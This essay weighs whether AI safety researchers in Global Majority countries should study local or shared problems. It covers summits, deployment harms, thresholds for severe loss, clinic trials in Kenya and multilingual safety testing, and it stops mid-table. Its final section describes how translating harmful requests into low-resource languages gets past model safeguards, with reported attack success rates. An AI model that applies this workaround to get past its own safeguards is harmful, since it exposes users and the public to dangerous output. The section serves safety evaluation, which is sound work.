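# Local or shared problems: what AI safety research should Global Majority countries do?

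## What is being proposed, and what would count as copying?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, ranging from everyday failures, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice, to catastrophes, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help. AI security is the related work of protecting AI systems and their users from attack and misuse. Companies, universities and public institutes in a few rich countries do most of this research, close to the firms that build the most capable systems. Researchers and governments elsewhere increasingly want to take part. They usually have little money and few trained people, so they have to choose between studying problems particular to their own countries and joining the work on shared problems, whose solutions would be useful wherever people build or use advanced AI.

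Many authors now call the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania outside the rich West the Global Majority. *The myth of the global majority* (2024), a hostile column in The Spectator Australia, quotes a statement in which Rosemary Campbell-Stephens traces the label to her work preparing school leaders in London between 2003 and 2011. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the group by its history of economic marginalisation and racial classification, and leaves the Middle East off its list of regions. On any definition, the members differ so much in means that advice suited to one may be useless to another. When *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) surveyed them, the United Arab Emirates had its own family of large models, while no country in the non-Latin Caribbean had published a national AI strategy.

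Much of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Researchers study them with evaluations, structured tests of what a system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. For example, a tester might ask a model for help with a cyberattack in a hundred phrasings and count how often it complies. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of test items, so that different models can be given the same test. Evaluators look partly for model risk, which comes from what the model itself is able or inclined to do. A model that will explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous wherever it runs. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with the people and institutions around it, as when a clinic without a doctor relies on a chatbot's diagnosis. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced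 AI and study its risks, though some use "security" or other words in their names.

Governments have negotiated over this agenda at a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which singles out frontier models for their potential to do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments agreed there to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, and the UK Government's (2023) list of them includes none from Africa or Latin America. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added plans for a network of safety institutes. In Paris in February 2025, the emphasis moved to inclusion and sustainability, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration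 (DW, 2025). New Delhi, in February 2026, was the first summit of the series in the Global South, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described a week with much investment and few binding commitments. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The New Delhi declaration, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" instead.

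### The recommendation and the argument around it

Joanna Wiaterek and Jared Perlo (2025) offered advice on what researchers in these countries should do in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, which appeared between the Paris and New Delhi summits. Wiaterek co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, and Perlo is a policy analyst at the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). The paper lists CeSIA as "Center for AI Safety", which is also the name of a different, American organisation.

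They advise that safety and security (S&S) research in Global Majority countries "should not strive to replicate existing S&S efforts" and should concentrate on locally relevant issues. They give three examples. Researchers could develop better measures of AI's effects on things that matter more in their countries, such as the informal economy. This includes street trading, day labour and unregistered workshops, which fall outside official registration and labour law and which a study of company payrolls would miss. Researchers could also build culturally appropriate tools for measuring what AI systems can do. Finally, they could measure the safety of models in local languages, many of which are low-resource, meaning that there is little digital text or data for training and testing a model.

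Wiaterek and Perlo do not describe the capability tests further, but Okolo had suggested similar tests eight months earlier. American developers had advertised their models' scores on the US bar exam, and she proposed that researchers also test models on the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

The language example has since become more complicated. Singh and colleagues report that at New Delhi thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, promised to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The pledge is voluntary, but if the companies keep it, a university group that tests models in its own language could end up replicating their work. It would then need to ask what it can learn that the companies will not.

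Wiaterek and Perlo published a two-page extended abstract, and the reference list takes up a good part of it. The recommendation and its examples occupy two sentences. These assert the point without giving evidence that researchers in poorer countries waste effort on copying, estimating how much is lost, or defining "replicate". A text of that length could hardly do more, but anyone who wants to assess the advice has to look elsewhere for the evidence.

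The two sentences also belong to a larger argument about whether poorer countries can afford safety. Wiaterek and Perlo write that governments believe they must either regulate AI's risks or encourage its growth, and they call this a false dichotomy. They argue that laws, agencies and trained staff help a country build an AI industry that lasts. People use systems they trust, and that trust depends on safeguards that fit their circumstances. A government with its own safety priorities also depends less on foreign suppliers. The recommendation on research follows most naturally from the point about trust, because fitting a safeguard to a place requires first finding out what goes wrong there.

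A few weeks before the abstract came out, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a longer version for policymakers, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. In it, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) cite nuclear power and Kenyan mobile money as precedents for safety that brings benefits. They warn that generic global frameworks "often miss deployment-specific vulnerabilities and opportunities". This is the closest they come to giving a reason for local research, and they leave out the advice against replication.

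They cite the 2022 ransomware attack on more than twenty Costa Rican government agencies, which they say cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. (They also repeat an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The percentage and the dollar figure cannot both be right, because $4.12 billion is well under 1% of the continent's output.) The Costa Rican attack gives small countries a good reason to spend money on security, but it does little to show that the research should be local, because ransomware gangs use much the same techniques everywhere and a defence that worked in Costa Rica would probably work in richer countries too.

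Wiaterek and Perlo also don't want poorer countries to leave the largest dangers to others. Just before their advice on research, they propose that regional bodies such as the African AI Council pool scientific talent and speak for their regions on potentially catastrophic risks. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) had set out the African part of this plan in May, calling for a permanent regional task force to carry out evaluations suited to African conditions. The paper adds that its framing "is not intended to downplay the universal nature of AI risks", and names human extinction as one possible outcome. But a council will have trouble speaking with authority about catastrophic risks if the region's researchers have all taken the advice to work on something else.

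Brookings had opened this discussion in February 2025 with a series of commentaries, *AI Safety and the Global Majority*. In her introduction, Okolo argued that safety research rests on Western assumptions and gives too much weight to speculative future dangers relative to present harms. Her contributors, who covered five regions, disagreed about what safety is. Several spoke at a 2025 Brookings webinar, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*. Maia Levy Daniel, who wrote on Latin America, said that "safety" has no perfect Spanish translation, because *seguridad* means both safety and security. Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, wanted a definition broad enough to include economic resilience and control over data. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking on Oceania, dismissed the effort to control future systems as "silicon theology" and talked about the water and electricity that data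 centres use now. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, said safety meant preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow.

Jam Kraprayoon co-wrote one of the commentaries, *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025). At the webinar, he spoke about criminals who use AI to improve their cyberattacks, a danger that rich countries already study. Large scam operations work out of Myanmar and Cambodia, and he argued that testing how much AI helps such groups requires people who understand how they operate.

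Kereopa-Yorke and Kraprayoon both object to the exclusion of their regions, but their objections lead to different research. Researchers should replace the existing agenda if it is mistaken, but join it if it is sound and merely lacks people with the relevant knowledge. Wiaterek and Perlo recommend against replication, but it is unclear which of these responses they have in mind, partly because the two main words in their recommendation are vague.

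### "Replicate" and "local"

A research group can copy a topic from laboratories in London and San Francisco, such as whether frontier models deceive their testers. A copied topic can still lead to a new question. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* starts from the familiar worry about very powerful systems and examines how they could affect countries with weak state institutions, economies built on labour-intensive exports, and recurring armed conflict.

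Copying a method is different, and usually takes less work than inventing one. Okolo's proposal about school exams keeps the American procedure of giving a model an exam and marking it, but changes the exam. The governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration encouraged this kind of borrowing. They welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of tools and benchmarks that "all can access and adapt to their contexts", according to the text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade.

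Governments can copy institutions as well. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposed an African AI Safety Institute when no country on the continent hosted one. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo preferred their regional task force because they thought it would use fewer resources and could start sooner than separate national bodies. The countries that invented this kind of institute have since altered theirs. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the United States turned its own into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation with more emphasis on national security, as Singh and colleagues recount.

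Scientists mostly use "replicate" in another sense, to mean repeating a study to check its result. A finding from one laboratory, about one version of one model, in English, may not hold anywhere else, and finding out requires running the test again. Wiaterek and Perlo probably do not mean this, since they write of replicating "efforts", but a funder who applied their sentence literally would still reject such a study.

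Outside research, copying can even be welcome. Another New Delhi initiative, the Global AI Impact Commons, aims to help countries replicate successful uses of AI. Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now in pilot use in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition.

A project can be local in the question it asks, such as whether advice from a chatbot changes what grain traders in Kumasi earn. It can also be local in its data, in who benefits, or in who decides what to study, and it can easily be local in one of these ways without the others. When a Californian company tests its model in Yoruba, the data come from West Africa and Yoruba speakers may benefit, but the company sets the agenda. Kereopa-Yorke complained about this sort of arrangement at the Brookings webinar, saying that outsiders treat Indigenous people as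 "an extraction source rather than colleagues". Conversely, if Kenya's government asked Kenyan scientists to study how humans might lose control of a frontier model, the agenda would be Kenyan even if the study used no Kenyan data. But Chege pointed out that developers decide which parts of their models to release and to whom, so a team in Nairobi can choose its question and still lack the access to answer it.

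Suppose a team in Kano, in northern Nigeria, wants to know whether a medical chatbot is safe for people who write to it in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers. The team downloads free testing software from a British institute. Nurses at nearby clinics write the test questions, about a feverish infant, say, or the dose of a malaria drug. The software sends each question to the chatbot, records the reply and passes it to a grader, who checks it against a list of dangerous errors. The research question, the data and the patients who stand to benefit are local, but the method is British. If a London foundation paid for the study and chose medicine as the subject, the agenda is at least partly British too.

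Small changes to the project would change how it should be described. The team could save the nurses' time by translating a British set of questions, but then it would be borrowing its data as well, and some of the approved answers would be wrong in Kano, such as advice to ring 999. It could also run the British questions in English, on the same chatbot, to see whether a published score holds up. That would be replication in the scientific sense, and the team has good reason to do it, because without an English score to compare with the Hausa one, a bad result in Hausa might only mean that the chatbot is bad at medicine in every language.

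A rule against copying methods would make the team write its own software, which could take months and would yield scores that are hard to compare with anyone else's. Wiaterek and Perlo are unlikely to want that. But their advice would affect the team's choice of topic, steering it away from problems such as deception by frontier models. The best argument for doing so is that research has spillovers, meaning that work funded in one place benefits people elsewhere. If a laboratory in London learns how to stop models from deceiving their testers, Nigerians may well benefit too, but the laboratory is unlikely to write the nurses' questions.

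## What can safety tests designed elsewhere miss?

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that safety tests designed elsewhere leave out a whole category of harm. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy think tank, and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. She thinks international safety work concentrates on model risks, such as deception, cyberattack and help with biological weapons, and overlooks deployment risks. These can arise even when a model passes every frontier evaluation. Orembo's examples of such risks include a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts informal workers out of borrowing, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, and an automated welfare system with no route of appeal.

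She adds that the usual safety instruments, such as transparency reports, risk tiers and companies' voluntary promises, depend on working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity and connectivity, jobs that generate records, and a press able to expose failures. Suppose a lender discloses that its scoring model turns down market traders twice as often as salaried clerks with similar debts. With those institutions in place, a newspaper may report the figure, a regulator may demand an explanation and a rejected trader may sue. Without them, the lender can publish the figure and keep turning the traders down.

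Orembo's article is an opinion piece, and she doesn't say how often any of this happens. Her examples could also occur in rich countries, so the difference she describes is mostly in how likely someone is to notice and correct a harm. The two categories also overlap. If a medical chatbot gives worse answers in Hausa than in English, the weakness is in the model, but people may not notice it until a clinic in Kano starts using the chatbot. A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks also does more damage where defences are poor.

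### The United Nations panel

To support her argument, Orembo cites the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in which 40 experts serving in a personal capacity reviewed existing research. The panel found that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies are skewed towards large firms and formal jobs. It warned that policy based on this evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

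Results can differ even between rich countries. The panel contrasts the United States, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, with Denmark, where researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that one technology can have different effects under different institutions. (The American figure covers only young workers, so part of the gap may come from comparing different groups.)

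The United Nations panel largely agrees with Orembo about poorer countries. It considers the Global South disproportionately exposed because countries there rely on foreign software, have less capacity to limit damage or recover from it, and are poorly represented in the data, so systems work less well there. Most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, not just the model. In one of its examples, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

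Orembo slightly overstates the report when she says the panel warned that AI is least predictable in low-resource environments. The report documents that AI performs worse there and that there is less evidence about it. It also treats loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks as dangers to every country, so it doesn't support dropping model risk from the agenda.

### Why a test result may not carry over

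Orembo is mostly concerned with slow, everyday harm. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about disasters in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of them work at African research organisations, including the ILINA Program. They argue that evaluators may be missing ways in which AI could, under African conditions, cause mass death or economic ruin.

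Their argument starts with two mistakes that earlier researchers had named. In the "framing trap", a tester examines a model's outputs without considering the people and equipment around it. In the "portability trap", someone assumes that a tool that worked in one society will work in another. A tester who falls into the first trap will probably fall into the second, because a result obtained without considering the surroundings seems to apply anywhere.

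Safety tests designed elsewhere can also miss the conditions in which AI tools are used. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, below the World Health Organization's threshold of 4.45 for universal health coverage. Meanwhile, in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

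These weaknesses also compound one another. Ireri and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that is critical in itself, such as a water supply, from infrastructure that is critical because other systems depend on it. Electricity is critical in both ways, so when the power fails, a clinic may lose its lights, its vaccine refrigerator and the phone mast that connects it to its chatbot at once. A nurse who has come to rely on the chatbot then has to handle the outage without it. An evaluation that sends a model medical questions over a good connection cannot reveal this problem, however hard the questions are.

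Ireri and colleagues argue that doctors adjust to the diseases and shortages they meet, but that an AI model may not do so reliably unless someone trains and tests it for that purpose. This is their reply to the objection that African doctors have always trained on research from elsewhere, apparently without disaster.

This evidence shows that test results from elsewhere could mislead, but not how often they do. The figures on electricity and staff describe the places where AI will run, but they don't measure how it performs there. To find out how much performance differs, researchers would have to test the same system under the original test conditions and the local ones. They could do part of that work anywhere. A laboratory in London can slow down its own connection, delete the blood test results from a patient's file and see what the model does. But it probably lacks someone who knows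 which breakdowns actually happen in a rural clinic.

### A framework for finding severe risks

Ireri and colleagues borrow three terms from the study of disasters to choose among possible dangers. A hazard is the source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm. Exposure is where the two meet, which in practice means the people and systems the hazard can reach.

Someone might use a model to write messages inciting violence between two ethnic groups. The person and the model are the hazard, and could be much the same in many countries. The vulnerabilities might include old grievances, few fact-checkers and a police force that one group distrusts. Exposure can be wide even where few people use the internet, because the messages can also spread by radio, text and gossip. A general test for hate speech might miss this danger if the messages rely on a local insult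 or rumour that the test's designers had never heard. Ireri and colleagues therefore propose testing whether a model will produce incitement tailored to particular local divisions.

They then add two conditions that a risk must meet before they call it severe. The first, amplification, is that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. This keeps attention on cases where fixing the AI would help, but it is hard to apply. Rwandan broadcasters incited mass killing in 1994 without AI, so an evaluator would have to estimate how many deaths a model adds to violence that might have broken out anyway.

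The second condition is that the harm must be sudden. Ireri and colleagues reason that a society can usually cope better with harm that builds up slowly, and they would class 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a societal impact of AI, outside their framework. This excludes Orembo's examples almost by definition, such as a credit score that keeps traders poor for twenty years. All of these researchers want more African testing, but a Nairobi team following Orembo would study lenders and welfare offices, while one following Ireri and colleagues would study massacres, epidemics and the collapse of power grids.

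They recommend different ways of turning the framework into tests, depending on the circumstances. A group with little money can start from comparable past events, such as earlier epidemics or infrastructure failures, and ask what AI would have changed. If local AI specialists are scarce, foreign ones can estimate what a model will be able to do, while local health officials and conflict analysts estimate what would follow. Where the state is weak, they suggest tracing each point at which a human is supposed to intervene and asking what would happen if the connection dropped at that moment. They concede that the framework is better at finding old dangers that AI worsens than at finding new ones. They think the mechanisms underlying misalignment, in which a model itself pursues the wrong goals, are the same everywhere.

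### How large is a severe loss?

The framework needs a threshold between severe and lesser harm. According to Ireri and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI set theirs at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on frontier AI sets much lower thresholds of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the companies' threshold of thousands of deaths, but also count hundreds of deaths within a few weeks as severe. For financial losses, they propose a threshold of 5% of a country's annual GDP.

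A disaster that costs $200 billion would hurt Kenya far more than Britain. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion and its foreign reserves are about $10 billion, so the loss would be roughly 150% of its annual output. Recovery would probably take decades and require an international bailout. Britain's GDP is about $3.6 trillion, so the same loss would be about 6% of its annual output, and Britain could cover it with $175 billion in reserves, some borrowing and insurance.

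| Country | Annual GDP | $200 billion loss, as share of GDP | $1 billion loss, as share of GDP | Proposed threshold (5% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 6% | 0.03% | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 150% | 0.8% | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 24,000% | 122% | about $40 million |

The bottom row is the best argument for a relative threshold, because it shows that a high enough absolute threshold excludes small countries however badly they are harmed. São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, has far less than $200 billion to lose. Even under California's figure, an AI-assisted attack could wipe out a year of the country's output without counting as a catastrophe on economic grounds.

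But a lower threshold doesn't by itself reveal a danger that people had overlooked. Criminals might use a model to write ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. If doing $40 million of damage in São Tomé takes the same skills as doing $180 billion of damage in Britain, the usual cybersecurity tests already cover those skills, and the new threshold only classes a smaller loss as "severe". The lower threshold can expose a new danger if a weaker attack is enough to cause that loss. A model that could never break into a large British bank might still be able to disable the one payment system that a small country depends on. An evaluator watching only for damage in the hundreds of billions would pass that model as safe. Researchers could find out whether such cases exist by testing models against the defences that small countries actually have.

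The proposal also has some odd results. US GDP is around $30 trillion, and 5% of that is $1.5 trillion, so the relative threshold would be more lenient for the United States than the one the companies use now. The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan put at 2.4% of GDP, would not qualify. The proposal keeps an absolute threshold for deaths, although São Tomé, with about 230,000 people, would find it far harder to absorb 2,000 deaths than Nigeria would. One can defend treating deaths and money differently on the ground that a life, unlike a dollar, is worth the same everywhere, but then the threshold no longer measures only what a society can survive.

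Ireri and colleagues admit that the exact percentage is debatable and expect to revise it. The idea probably works best for a national or regional body deciding which risks to study first. A company that releases one model worldwide would find it harder to use, because it would have to choose among nearly 200 thresholds. If it chose the lowest, a fairly ordinary fraud could count as a catastrophe.

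### What happened in the clinics

Researchers have studied a few deployed systems closely enough to check these arguments against experience. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) recounts an early case from Thailand, where Google tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software's accuracy on good photographs had not predicted the problems that arose in Thai clinics. Google's researchers had trained it on high-quality images, and it could not handle the poorer ones that the clinics produced. Nurses who already had too many patients had to take extra photographs, and slow internet connections caused further trouble. A false alarm could mean more time off work for a patient and a trip to a distant clinic.

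Similar screening has gone better in India, where the United Nations panel reports that AI has helped check more than 600,000 people. The panel partly credits an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment afterwards.

The most thorough evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, and often have no senior doctor to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The tool reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer must open and acknowledge it before continuing.

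*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with visits to clinicians who did not, covering 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked a set of the records for mistakes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that the tool would prevent one treatment error in about every 14 visits. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

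There are two reasons for caution about the error rates. First, seven of the eighteen authors worked at OpenAI and most of the others at Penda, so almost all of them had an interest in the result. Second, the physicians judged the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better.

A later randomized trial addressed much of this. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, confirmed by an expert panel. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

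The raw percentages are slightly better for the group without AI, but the groups were not spread evenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 of the patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit, or slight harm. This amounts to between 13 fewer failures and one more for every 1,000 people treated.

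Reviewers who read 2,000 of the trial's records were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in those from the AI group. But patients were no more satisfied, and the trial found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Judging the tool by the records alone, as the 2025 study mostly did, would have suggested more benefit to patients than the trial could detect. The United Nations panel also says that clinical AI in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes", but it cites a different paper, on how clinicians learn from the tool, and the randomized trial doesn't support the claim.

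Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They considered 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice in full less than a fifth of the time and ignored it in 23% of cases, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. No serious adverse event was traceable to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn, however, that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that measuring modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Rare benefits are just as hard to measure, because a single case hardly changes a percentage. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with leading her to a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

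Penda's experience supports the case for testing systems where people will use them. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. The team could not have used GPT-4o's benchmark scores to decide where to put the check. Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in a patient's history, and acting on them all would have changed the clinic's way of working more than was practical. Korom and colleagues report that the team made hundreds of such decisions.

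The Kenyan studies are weaker evidence for the argument about infrastructure. Penda's clinics are urban and private, with electronic records and regular audits of care. An American model that Penda had adapted to Kenyan guidelines caused no detectable harm there. This result is evidence against assuming that foreign systems will fail in Africa, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform in a public clinic with one nurse and no reliable electricity, where Ireri and colleagues expect problems.

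### Workers who leave few records

The informal economy, Wiaterek and Perlo's first example of a neglected local subject, has no equivalent of the notes that clinics keep. A woman who sells tomatoes from a table in a market probably keeps no accounts, and she may not separate the stall's money from her household's. If AI halved her income, official statistics might not change.

So far, economists have mostly measured exposure. They divide each occupation into tasks, judge which tasks AI could perform or speed up, and count the people who do that work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises estimates from the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect between 26% and 38% of jobs in Latin America. Informal workers are less exposed than formal ones, which protects them from losing their work to AI but also keeps them from becoming more productive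 with it. Informal workers make up more than two thirds of the workforce in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras.

An exposure score is a judgement about what a machine could do, and it can't show what has happened to anyone's income. It also misses effects that reach people through their customers and suppliers. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes five indirect routes. AI may change the prices that informal shops pay and charge. Call-centre staff may lose their jobs to AI and then spend less at nearby stalls. Lenders may use new kinds of data to approve people whom banks used to refuse, or to refuse people without a digital history. Platforms use algorithms to set the pay of drivers and couriers. A small shop may close because the offices around it did. A barber has almost no exposure on the usual scale, yet he could lose half his customers when the call centre next door lays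 off its staff. The paper describes these effects as likely but does not estimate the size of each one.

The platform route is the easiest to study, because apps record every job. The same paper cites a 2025 study of India's gig economy by Kumar and Narayanan, who found that algorithms already influence which jobs workers get and how platforms judge them. Many workers, however, believe a person makes these decisions, so a survey that only asked them whether AI had affected their work would produce the wrong result.

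Other researchers have studied people who sell services online. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) examines Kenyan freelancers' work task by task, since two people with the same job title may sell quite different services. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on Bangla transcripts from freelancers in Bangladesh. A language model translated the transcripts and did a first sort of the answers, and the author then checked how each one was sorted, a sensible precaution in a study of AI in a language other than English. But freelancers who find foreign clients through a website are much more visible than most informal workers, and we may learn little about the tomato seller from what happens to them.

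To measure an effect on people like her, researchers have to create the records themselves. In the earlier example of whether a chatbot's advice changes what grain traders in Kumasi earn, no list of traders exists, so the team first walks through the markets and makes one. It visits or phones each trader every week to ask about sales, stock, hours and debts, because few people can remember a month's profit accurately. It then chooses at random who gets the chatbot. It should assign whole markets rather than individual traders, because traders in the same market talk and compete. If half the traders in a market get better price information, they may take customers from the other half, and comparing the two groups would make that look like a gain for traders overall. The team must also find people who have given up trading, or its results will cover only those still in business.

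A study of this kind has to be large. If the standard deviation of profits equals their average and traders are independent of one another, the team needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or roughly 1,570 traders in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise at the usual 5% significance level. But traders in the same market tend to have good and bad weeks together. With 25 traders in each market and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the sample must be 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, times as large. The two groups would then need about 6,900 traders in total, spread across 276 markets, which may be more markets than the region has. Detecting a 20% rise would take only a quarter as many. Surveying everyone before the chatbot arrives, and several times afterwards, reduces the numbers further.

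Researchers can run an experiment like this on a tool they can hand out, but not on a lender's scoring system, which nobody can switch off for half a city. For the scoring system, they could compare applicants who scored just above the lender's cut-off with those just below it, who should be nearly identical except that one group got the loan. They would need the lender's data, and a separate household survey to find people who never applied because they had no smartphone. For the barber, they could track earnings in streets near call centres that cut jobs and in similar streets elsewhere, though it would be hard to prove that AI had caused the cuts.

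It may be more practical to add questions to existing government surveys. The United Nations panel wants countries to update their national statistics, and wants AI developers to give statisticians more access to data on how people use their products, while protecting privacy. A household survey that asked about loan refusals, platform pay and lost customers could reach people who have never used a chatbot and so do not appear in developers' data.

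## Do AI safeguards fail more often in less-resourced languages?

Wiaterek and Perlo's third example of local research, measuring how safe models are in local languages, has far more evidence behind it than the other two. Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with little digital text, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The gap is often very large in small models that anyone can download. In some of the best commercial models it has almost closed, at least on the tests researchers have tried, and a few models are less safe in English than in Swahili or Bengali.

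Developers rely on two main safeguards. They train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and they often add a filter, a second, usually smaller model that checks the conversation and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. Both learn mostly from English examples. A model can therefore learn enough Zulu from the web to explain how a fraud works, even though it was trained on almost no examples of refusals in Zulu.

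### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time (Said and Sani, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, 2025). Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 requests in each of ten languages, and also found weaker safeguards outside English, particularly in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese.

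Developers have since begun to fix this weakness, and recent tests usually find smaller gaps. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores models from 0 to 1 on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and overall. The other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower overall than in English, which implies a drop of about 0.04 in the other three languages, since English makes up a quarter of the overall score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the other languages. The test was too easy to show whether the two models with perfect scores are weaker in some languages than in others.

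Small models can still fail more often in less-resourced languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. That is far below the 79% from 2023, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the model, requests and languages all differ.

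### Separating the causes of a failure

A model may fail in Swahili because it is unsafe in every language, because it knows too little Swahili, or because the translator garbled the request, and a failure rate does not distinguish these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They put MultiJail's requests to 61 model configurations from five companies, ten times each in every language, and collected about 1.9 million responses. The configurations are only 16 models run at different randomness settings, mostly small or fast versions rather than the companies' best. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its verdicts, and one agreed with 93% of them and the other with 97%.

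Their method comes from school exams, where statisticians want to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the pupil is a model and a correct answer is a safe response:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

| Term | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model responds in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
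| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | How much harder this language makes requests in general | Language |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language than β and γ would predict | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

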